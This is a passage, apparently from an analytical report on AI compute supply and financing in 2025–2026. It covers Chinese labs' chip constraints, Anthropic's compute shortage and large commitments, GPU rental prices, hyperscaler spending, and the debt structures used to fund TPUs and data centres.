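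Labs also had trouble gathering enough Ascend chips in one place. Epoch AI notes that many chips had defects and that Chinese developers split the supply. DeepSeek's allocation of the newer Ascend 950 was reportedly 16,000 chips. Liang complained to investors that China had far too many companies building foundation models, each doing the same work with a small share of the resources.

### Why Chinese models were only months behind

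Chinese models stayed closer to the leading closed models than a severe chip shortage would suggest. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a combined index of tests 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.

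Both figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests. The open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Even so, the gap is small for such a large difference in compute. At OpenAI's growth rate of about fourfold a year, a lab with as much compute as OpenAI had 93 days ago would have 70% of its current total:

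4^(−93/365) ≈ 0.70

China as a whole had only slightly more compute than OpenAI, so it is very unlikely that any one Chinese lab had 70% of OpenAI's compute. DeepSeek's position in early 2025 was similar. If Patel's guess was right, DeepSeek had about an eighth as many chips as OpenAI, which is what OpenAI would have had 18 months earlier if its chip count grew fourfold a year. Yet by Raschka's measure DeepSeek's R1 model was only 130 days behind when it came out, so something other than the number of chips had made up about 14 months.

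The chip shortage later looked harmless partly because of gains in efficiency. DeepSeek had redesigned its models' KV cache to use 5% to 13% as much memory as the common method, and it could charge about a seventieth as much as OpenAI did for GPT-4 Turbo. Liang told investors that US labs had not become as good at cutting costs because they didn't have to. If he is right, the shortage caused some of the efficiency. Efficiency doesn't make a chip shortage less binding, because a lab that gets more out of each chip would gain more from having another one.

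It is also cheaper to follow than to lead, because a follower knows which approaches worked. US labs also accuse Chinese labs of training on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. Moonshot has replied that K3's improvement came mainly from its own architecture. 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro refutes the accusation, because Moonshot released it after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. The timing is suggestive, but Moonshot could have collected outputs before then.

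Plentiful chips don't guarantee a good model either. Amazon designs its own accelerators and faces no export controls, but its open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in December 2026, almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

Chinese labs might have had enough chips for training and lacked them mainly for serving users. DeepSeek's figures from February 2025 offer some support for this. DeepSeek calculated that R1 brought in about $562,000 on an average day, with a profit equal to 545% of its costs. Its costs were therefore about $87,000 a day, enough to rent roughly 1,800 GPUs at $2 an hour. By the end of that year, OpenAI was earning about a hundred times as much per day. DeepSeek could therefore keep most of its chips for research, although its business may have been small more because Liang had little interest in consumers than because it lacked chips.

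Tencent's account suggests the opposite for 2026. Chinese chips had become good enough to run efficient models, but training still depended on Nvidia's chips, many of them rented abroad. On that evidence, the controls limited training more than serving by late 2026, and Chinese labs stayed close to the frontier through efficiency, the advantages of following other labs, and gaps in the controls. Moonshot finished K3.1 Pro before BIS closed the largest legal gap, so the models Chinese labs train in 2027 will be a harder test of whether they can keep up.

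## Anthropic's shortage of compute in 2026

Anthropic spent the spring of 2026 rationing its customers' usage, even though no export rule stopped it from buying Nvidia's best chips and investors were eager to fund it.

### Revenue growth and usage limits

Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By the time it announced a large order for Google's TPUs in spring 2026, the figure had passed $30 billion. In May it reached $47 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* notes that the company didn't specify which part of the month it had scaled up. A good week can inflate such a figure, but Anthropic's actual revenue from April to June was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year.

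Much of the growth came from Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers, and agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. Anthropic also started from a weak position because it almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes. Anthropic cut subscribers' allowances at peak hours, and a source told Axios that the company also scheduled training around those hours to reduce costs. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's limits by promising to double its own subscribers' allowances.

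Limits on the API, the service that businesses build into their own software, are better evidence of lost sales than limits on flat-rate subscriptions, because API customers pay for each token. Businesses paying by use provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic raised the API limits for its Opus models considerably when it got more compute in May, so it had probably been turning away usage that customers would have paid full price for. However, API providers always set some limits, partly to stop one customer from crowding out the rest.

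### Renting GPUs in a rising market

Anthropic was looking for compute just as it became more expensive. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

The figures come from a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud providers, buyers and sellers, which SemiAnalysis checks against actual transactions. The firm also arranges some rentals and helps AI labs find GPUs, so it sees real offers but also has a reason to want customers to hurry.

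GPUs had also become very hard to rent. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some renters were dividing up their clusters and subletting them, and others were competing to pay $14 an hour for a Blackwell GPU on Amazon's spot market.

The 38% increase overstates how much more the big labs were paying. They usually rent blocks of 50 megawatts or more for four or five years, at prices that don't change with the market. The one-year market mainly serves smaller companies, along with labs that need extra capacity quickly. It is small compared with the long-term market, so a little extra demand from a lab can raise one-year prices a lot. Labs were also renewing their expiring H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market.

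Limited supply caused some of the shortage. Expensive memory had raised server prices, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected to earn enough from them.

### Why an old chip gained value

The H100 was more than three years old by then, and many analysts had expected its rental price to keep falling. Dylan Patel puts the full cost of owning and running one at $1.40 an hour over five years. He calculates that if renters could get as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would be worth about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, because newer chips do much more work per dollar.

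But renters could not get enough new chips, so the value of an H100 depended on how much they could earn with it, which had gone up. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4 and uses fewer weights to produce each token, so the same H100 can produce more text, and customers will pay more for that text. Patel knew of AI labs that had agreed to rent H100s for two or three years at up to $2.40 an hour, even though the chips had already been running for about two years.

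If an H100 at $0.98 an hour is as good value as a GB200 at $2.20, as in the 2025 comparison, an H100 at $2.35 matches a GB200 at:

$2.35 × (2.20 ÷ 0.98) ≈ $5.30

Renters who paid $2.35 either faced Blackwell prices around that level or couldn't find Blackwell chips. But the ratio varies with the type of work, and SemiAnalysis reports that H100s were still the best value for some training.

### Patel's estimate of four gigawatts

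In March 2026 Patel estimated how much more compute Anthropic would need by the end of the year. Its annualised revenue had recently been growing by as much as $6 billion a month, and he assumed that this would continue for ten months:

$6 billion × 10 = $60 billion of added annual revenue

From press reports of Anthropic's profit margins, he estimated that serving those customers would take about $40 billion of compute a year. Renting a gigawatt cost roughly $10 billion a year, so:

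$40 billion ÷ $10 billion = 4 gigawatts

Patel thought Anthropic had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of compute at the time. It would have to more than double that in ten months, even if it added none for research.

His revenue forecast was slightly low. Annualised revenue grew by an average of $7.6 billion a month between December and May. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so annualised revenue was still growing by about $7 billion a month.

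Patel's compute forecast looks too high. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, including compute for research. That was 48 cents for each dollar of revenue, while Patel had assumed 67 cents for serving customers alone. At 48 cents, the extra $60 billion of revenue would have needed 2.9 gigawatts.

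The true figure may be lower still. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic only $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.28 billion, or 15 cents per dollar. At that rate, $60 billion of revenue would need less than one gigawatt. But Kahn also puts research compute at $9.7 billion, while *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's entire compute bill at about $9 billion. The two must be counting different things, so the split between research and customers is uncertain.

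Anthropic's cost per dollar of revenue could be low even if the company was short of compute. In its filing, Anthropic attributed the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. Revenue would also grow faster than that cost if it filled its servers and then began to ration them.

### How much compute to commit to

Anthropic had to sign for its compute before it knew how many customers it would have. In May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company could grow 80-fold that year, according to a New York Times article quoted by Parekh, in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*. Revenue had nearly tripled in the first quarter, and tripling every quarter for a year gives:

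3⁴ = 81

In the third quarter revenue grew by 45%. At that rate, a year's growth would be:

1.45⁴ ≈ 4.4

Two forecasts made six months apart, with the same method, would therefore differ by a factor of 18.

A hypothetical example shows why a company might deliberately buy too little compute. Suppose a gigawatt costs $10 billion a year and brings in $20 billion if customers use it, a ratio close to Anthropic's. Suppose also that there is a one-in-three chance that customers will need 3 gigawatts next year and a two-in-three chance that they will need 10.

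| Commitment | Profit if customers need 3 GW | Profit if customers need 10 GW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | $30 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 10 GW | –$40 billion | $100 billion | about $53 billion |

The larger commitment is much better on average, but it would give a company with $30 billion in the bank a one-in-three chance of going bankrupt. A company with $60 billion could take the risk. So more money can increase a lab's compute even when the lab can already pay this year's rent, because it lets the lab survive a bad guess.

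Axios reported that Amodei defended Anthropic's caution on these grounds, saying there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute. He indicated that he would rather lose some customers for a while.

OpenAI took more risk than Anthropic. Besides Microsoft, Google and Amazon, it signed with Oracle, CoreWeave and SoftBank's energy business, which had never built a data centre. Patel recalls that for about four months in late 2025 other suppliers refused to deal with OpenAI because they didn't think it could pay, and that shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell sharply. Then OpenAI raised $110 billion, and the suppliers resumed dealing with it.

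Patel thought Anthropic's caution was a serious mistake because the company would have to use providers it had previously considered too unreliable, pay high prices for whatever was left, or let cloud companies run its models in return for a share of the revenue. Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing him, also objected that it seemed inconsistent for Amodei to worry about having too much compute when he expected AI to match "a data center of geniuses" within a few years, which would be worth trillions of dollars.

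Timing matters more than that objection implies. A company that is right about the technology still has to pay for a year of idle data centres if the revenue arrives a year late.

Patel's forecast also weakens his criticism. He expected both labs to finish 2026 with five or six gigawatts, with OpenAI slightly ahead. If so, Anthropic lost some months of sales and some money through caution, but didn't fall permanently behind. OpenAI also faced shortages despite its larger commitments, as shown by its closing of Sora that spring.

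### Longer waits for larger amounts

A lab that needs more compute also has to commit to it earlier. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to obtain compute at different levels of investment:

| What the lab needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
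| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the time a project takes. Epoch AI argues that this will slow growth, because few investors will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Most will fund part of it and see what it earns before deciding whether to fund more, and they will have to wait longer for those results as projects get larger. On this reasoning, a lab that would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 might not have it until about 2035.

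Anthropic would have had to order data centres in 2023 or 2024 to have enough compute in 2026, because centres of the size it needed would have taken two or three years to build. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Nobody would have lent a company of that size the money for several gigawatts, even if its chief executive had been willing to take the risk. Anthropic could have avoided part of the shortage, but probably not all of it, by reserving more compute in 2025 from cloud companies that were already building data centres.

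The slowdown that Epoch AI predicted had not reached the leading labs by late 2026. Epoch AI had assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but in November 2026 it estimated that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Higher prices account for some of the growth in spending. The labs could also add compute faster than new data centres opened, as long as they could take over capacity that other companies had built.

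### The deal for Colossus

In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, the data centre that xAI had built in Memphis. The deal with SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic expected to have access within the month, while a new data centre of that size would normally have taken a year or two to build.

Elon Musk said Colossus 1 was available because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Anthropic got a mixture of older H100s and H200s and newer GB200s at the site, as TechInformed reports.

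On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits and stopped reducing them at peak times. It hadn't yet received all the new capacity, so it was presumably relying on other recent deals too, or had been holding some compute back until it knew that more was coming.

By June SpaceX had disclosed that Anthropic could pay it up to $45 billion by May 2029, according to the investment firm InterCapital. If that had covered only the original 300 megawatts, the price would have been:

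$45 billion ÷ 3 years ÷ 0.3 gigawatts = $50 billion per gigawatt a year

That is five times the usual rate and matches the highest prices SemiAnalysis reported in August for compute available soon. But InterCapital says the sum covers both Colossus sites, so Anthropic may have paid a much smaller premium.

The two companies then signed more agreements, and by October the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion. Zinner reports that payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, once SpaceX had delivered everything. That is $37 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter.

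Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel these agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic was therefore still being cautious when it bought this much compute, because it could stop paying if demand fell. But SpaceX can also take the capacity back.

### Cash and commitments in the October filing

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The filing gave the first detailed account of its long-term obligations, which Zinner and Forlini describe:

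| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $114.5 billion, minimum | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion, minimum | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion, minimum | To May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion, maximum | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
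| Google and others, for more TPU capacity | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery and other conditions |
| Partners running data centres for Anthropic | $125.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Not reported |

News reports gave very different totals because they counted different items. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion, Kahn up to $750 billion and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. Kahn also puts the minimum that Anthropic had pledged to its four main suppliers at $389.9 billion. That figure includes the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, most of which Anthropic can cancel. The remaining $269.4 billion is the combined minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

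Two weeks later Anthropic amended the filing and reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of it for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of this was due in the 12 months after September.

Anthropic could easily pay that. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion, and that its business had brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in the first half of the year. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

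The later years are harder to cover. Anthropic expected $451.6 billion of the obligations to fall before the end of 2030. After the first year, that leaves about $117 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In June, its customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future services, and most can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic was offering discounts to businesses that would commit to several years.

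Within a year, Anthropic went from deliberately buying too little compute to owing more than $900 billion. The earlier caution may still have been right. In 2025 Anthropic had less than a fifth of its later revenue and far less cash, so the same commitments would have been much riskier.

### Chips, time or willingness to take risk

Chips were scarce worldwide in spring 2026, but Anthropic's main problem was that other companies had already reserved them. Colossus 1 shows that a lab with enough money could still get 220,000 GPUs in weeks if another company was willing to give them up, but few sites like it were available.

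Long contracts also limited how much compute Anthropic could safely rent. Anthropic raised $30 billion in early 2026, enough to rent three gigawatts for a year at Patel's price of $10 billion each. But suppliers of large clusters wanted contracts of about five years, which would have brought the total to $150 billion. Anthropic could pay for the first year, but it would have risked the company's survival on being able to pay for the other four.

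Anthropic would therefore have had more compute in 2026 if it had been willing to take more risk in 2025. By the time the shortage was obvious, taking more risk could mostly buy capacity for 2027 and later. Anthropic paid a premium for compute it could use immediately largely because it had waited.

The extra compute didn't speed up Anthropic's growth. The company's spending on compute rose about 75%, from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third, while its revenue rose 45%. Half of the third-quarter spending was on short-term compute, by Rijo's account, and some of the increase came from research and higher prices, so the capacity available to customers grew by less than 75%. Mowshowitz blames the slower growth mainly on Anthropic's models, several of which users disliked, and on strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, compute was limiting Anthropic's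 sales in the spring but limited them less by the autumn.

Earlier orders from Anthropic would have done less for the industry as a whole. By Patel's account, Google requested extra wafers too late in 2025. If Anthropic had ordered its TPUs six months sooner, Google might have got those wafers, but TSMC would have had fewer left for Nvidia and its customers.

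## Raising money for compute, 2023 to mid-2026

Anthropic bought too little compute in 2025 partly because it feared bankruptcy. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had much less reason to worry, because older businesses such as advertising and office software paid for their data centres. Labs without such a business had to persuade investors, lenders or suppliers to share the risk.

### Hyperscalers' spending and cash flow

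Capital spending covers things a company expects to use for years, such as buildings and servers. Charles Fitzgerald has tracked it at the largest cloud companies for a decade on his website, Platformonomics. The table combines Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* with the 2026 plans that Fitzgerald collected in October in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). All figures are in billions of dollars, and rounding explains small differences in the totals.

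| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) | Cash from operations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 84 | 135 | 220 | 140 |
| Google | 32 | 53 | 92 | 195–205 | 165 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 | 161 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 116 |
| Total | 155 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 | 581 |

In 2025 the four companies could have invested about $165 billion more without borrowing. Epoch AI finds that capital spending at these four and Oracle grew by about 70% a year from mid-2023 to early 2026, while their operating cash flow grew by 23%. If cash flow had limited spending, the two would have grown at similar rates.

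Some of the companies may still have spent less than they wanted to because they were trying to please shareholders, not because they lacked funds. Fitzgerald thinks Google did this for several years before 2024.

Several hyperscalers cut spending at some point, but a lack of funds doesn't explain any of the cuts. Amazon's cloud business and Meta spent less in 2023 than in 2022. Amazon was still absorbing what it had built during the pandemic, and Meta was redirecting its plans towards AI. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of capacity and told investors its spending would grow more slowly, then reversed that forecast a quarter later. Fitzgerald doesn't know why. Microsoft was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI at the time, and in 2025 its operations still brought in about $42 billion more than it invested.

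Microsoft also lowered its capital spending forecast for 2026 twice. Platformonomics shows it falling from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July. According to UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade*, Microsoft's investment plans had not changed, but an accounting change moved some of the spending into operating costs. The further cut to $170 billion in October came from late deliveries by companies providing capacity for Microsoft, so in that case a shortage of finished capacity was holding back spending.

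The hyperscalers' free cash flow, which is the cash from operations left after capital spending, shrank quickly in 2026. For Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, the combined total fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow was negative at Amazon (−$33.5 billion), Alphabet (−$9.1 billion) and Meta (−$2.1 billion) and positive at Microsoft ($18.6 billion), according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also had negative free cash flow that quarter, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

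Based on trends up to early 2026, Epoch AI had expected Alphabet to reach that point around the start of 2027 and Meta around autumn 2027. Part of Alphabet's shortfall was temporary, because it paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and was building up stocks of TPUs to sell. But its free cash flow would have been negative even without the fine.

By then, the companies had begun to raise outside money. According to Axios' *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout* (2026), Alphabet announced plans in June 2026 to sell up to $80 billion of shares, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. That would cover about 40% of its capital spending for the year. Capital Brief reported that Alphabet said customers wanted more AI services than it could supply.

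Meta used a separate company to build its data centres in Louisiana. Meta owns 20% of the $27 billion project, will lease the buildings, and has guaranteed the other investors a return if it doesn't renew the lease. By October it had a similar arrangement in Texas, and the two projects were expected to cost $41 billion. Meta's 20% share is about $8 billion, so other investors will provide about $33 billion that Meta would otherwise have needed before the buildings opened.

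Money therefore wasn't limiting the hyperscalers up to mid-2026, although they had to start seeking outside funding. Their budgets overstate how much compute they were adding. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of its planned spending to higher memory prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. That $25 billion was 13% of the $190 billion Microsoft then planned to spend, and it bought no additional memory.

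Some of the money was for later years. Patel says that Google's 2026 budget of about $180 billion included construction of data centres for 2027 and deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029.

### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Three smaller labs gave up competing at the frontier in 2024, and their founders joined larger companies.

Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. That was enough to pay for the 22,000 H100s it wanted. Inflection said about a million people used Pi each day, but Pi was free, so the company had little revenue to help pay for the next generation of hardware. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models, according to press reports.

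Adept, which was building AI agents to operate office software, raised $350 million in March 2023. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and several of his colleagues. Of the three labs, Adept blamed money most directly, saying that continuing to build its own general-purpose models would have required a lot of attention to fundraising.

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played fictional characters. It had around 20 million monthly users, but most used the free version. In August 2024 Google rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI said it would rely more on other companies' models, which would spare it much of the cost of training its own.

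All three were short of money for the next generation of models, probably mainly because they lacked paying customers. Anthropic was also small in 2023, with a compute bill of only $433 million, but it found businesses that would pay by use, and investors kept funding it. The size of Google's payment suggests that Character.AI's founders may have left because the offer was very good, rather than because the company was about to run out of money.

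These labs' failures probably had little effect on the world's total compute. Nvidia could sell other customers any H100s the labs didn't buy, and the researchers who moved to Microsoft, Amazon and Google had more compute there than before.

### Doubts about OpenAI's ability to pay

OpenAI had many more customers, but it had also promised to spend much more. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing power and energy, while expecting revenue of $20 billion for the year. The bank HSBC calculated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion of funding even if its revenue exceeded $200 billion by 2030.

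OpenAI had borrowed very little. It had arranged a $4 billion credit facility with several banks but hadn't used it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). Instead, its partners were borrowing to build its data centres. SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed $30 billion, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the developer Crusoe had taken $28 billion in loans. If OpenAI stopped paying, these companies would still owe the money.

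In late 2025 investors began to worry about how compute was being financed. In December Oracle confirmed that Blue Owl, a regular partner, would not invest in its planned data centre in Michigan, and Oracle's shares fell, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025). The Information reported that lenders were demanding higher interest from companies that depended on payments from OpenAI. In January 2026 IFR's *OpenAI faces financial crunch point* (2026) put OpenAI's shortfall for the year at $20 billion. That estimate came from investment banks that were pitching OpenAI for work and so had reason to emphasise how much money it needed.

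Patel says suppliers refused to deal with OpenAI for four months. The refusals can't have lasted throughout late 2025, because OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud business in November, as Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of AI companies' finances, notes. But Patel's four months fit well if the refusals started soon after that agreement, because OpenAI announced its new funding on 27 February 2026.

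OpenAI's announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), gives a total of $110 billion: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. However, Tom's Hardware reported that $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on conditions that the companies didn't disclose. The remaining $75 billion was almost four times the shortfall that the banks had estimated. Even without any revenue, it would have paid for 18 months of compute at OpenAI's planned 2026 rate of $50 billion a year. But it would have covered only about 5% of the $1.4 trillion of commitments.

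Nvidia and Amazon, which provided up to $80 billion of the $110 billion, also sell OpenAI chips and compute. Where's Your Ed At suggests that Amazon was in effect giving OpenAI money to spend with Amazon. Even if so, the deal mattered because suppliers who had worried about payment now held shares in OpenAI and accepted some of the risk that it would fail. The money could not increase the supply of chips that month.

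In November 2025 OpenAI told The Irish Times that the compute shortage was its biggest constraint. It could also have been short of credit at the time. Its compute that month depended on contracts from earlier years, while the refusals Patel describes would have reduced its supply from 2026 onwards.

Any lasting damage seems to have been small. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI expected its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, only slightly slower than before.

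### How Anthropic borrowed for its chips

In November 2025, while suppliers were hesitating over OpenAI, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue was then less than $9 billion. In August 2026 Epoch AI used the project to test whether AI labs could borrow enough to keep growing. It identified almost $50 billion of debt, much of it arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

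The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. The investment firm Apollo led the lenders, who also included Blackstone and several global banks. They lent the money to a company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, which buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

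The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never have much more money at risk than there is equipment to sell. They expected to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

The debt has three parts, called tranches, with different levels of risk:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
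| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, has given the A1 and A2 lenders a backstop, a promise to cover losses if Anthropic defaults. In a default, Broadcom could take over Anthropic's lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If a sale didn't raise enough to repay those lenders, Broadcom would pay the difference, up to a reported $29 billion. Broadcom earns money when Google deploys more TPUs, so it has a reason to help Anthropic pay for them. It also has a long record of stable income, while Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly but only for a short time.

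The A2 rate was 2.75 percentage points lower than the B rate, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that gap. The A2 lenders also get their money back before the B lenders, so they would have accepted a lower rate even without the promise.

A hypothetical example shows how the two protections differ. Suppose Anthropic defaults while it owes the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sell for either $32 billion or $15 billion.

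| Sale price of the racks | A1 and A2 lenders, without a backstop | A1 and A2 lenders, with the backstop | B lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | $2 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion | Nothing |

At $32 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders recover everything without Broadcom's help, while the B lenders lose more than half their money. Part of the 2.75 points pays the B lenders for that risk. Broadcom's promise matters only at the lower price, where it would have to pay $15 billion. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap as the backstop's maximum value and can't say how much lower the true value is.

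The gap also doesn't show how much investors would have lent without Broadcom. They provided $4.5 billion at 8.5%, but they might not have lent $34.5 billion without a backstop at any reasonable rate. The backstop may have affected how much Anthropic could borrow more than the interest it paid. Anthropic could have afforded the higher rate if lenders had been willing, since the extra $660 million would have been about 1% of its annualised revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

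### Five data centres with Google's support

The TPUs also need buildings and electricity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, is renting five data centres and will provide the capacity to Anthropic. A separate company owns each site and borrowed the money to build it, about $15.2 billion in total, before construction began. Epoch AI gives the capacity and debt of each project:

| Data centre | Developer | Power for servers | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
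|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | – | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

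Debt per megawatt varies a lot, perhaps because some of the buildings cost more or because their developers are putting in less of their own money.

Fluidstack's rent will repay the lenders, and Google has promised to cover part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay to end the lease, with the money going towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf.

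Google's promise at Lake Mariner takes effect only when Fluidstack's lease begins, as each building is ready. Until then, lenders depend on TeraWulf's promise to fund the completion of the buildings. The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75% interest, well above the A2 rate on the TPU debt, even though a large company supports both. Epoch AI thinks lenders are charging for the risk of construction delays and for the limits on Google's promise. Lake Mariner has no unsupported tranche to compare with, so nobody can calculate how much the promise saved.

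Using several developers also meant that construction could proceed at all five places at once, because each developer already had a site, a power connection and permits. Anthropic and Fluidstack were thus using borrowed money to avoid some of the wait for electricity.

### How far the Anthropic example extends

Epoch AI concludes that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors had lent almost $50 billion for Anthropic when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, and they had accepted some risk without Broadcom's protection. By May Anthropic's revenue was about five times higher, which should have made similar loans easier to get. Each repayment would also give later lenders a record to judge by.

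But the example depends heavily on other companies' credit. Only $4.5 billion, or 13%, of the TPU debt had no backstop. Epoch AI acknowledges this, and its conclusion applies best to labs whose suppliers can afford to guarantee their debts and want more sales enough to do so. Adept had no such supplier in 2024. Anthropic was also the fastest-growing independent lab, so lenders' enthusiasm for it doesn't show how they would treat a weaker borrower.

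It is harder to tell whether the arrangement can grow. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use it for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by the end of 2028, for several labs including OpenAI. At up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require:

20 × $34.5 billion = $690 billion

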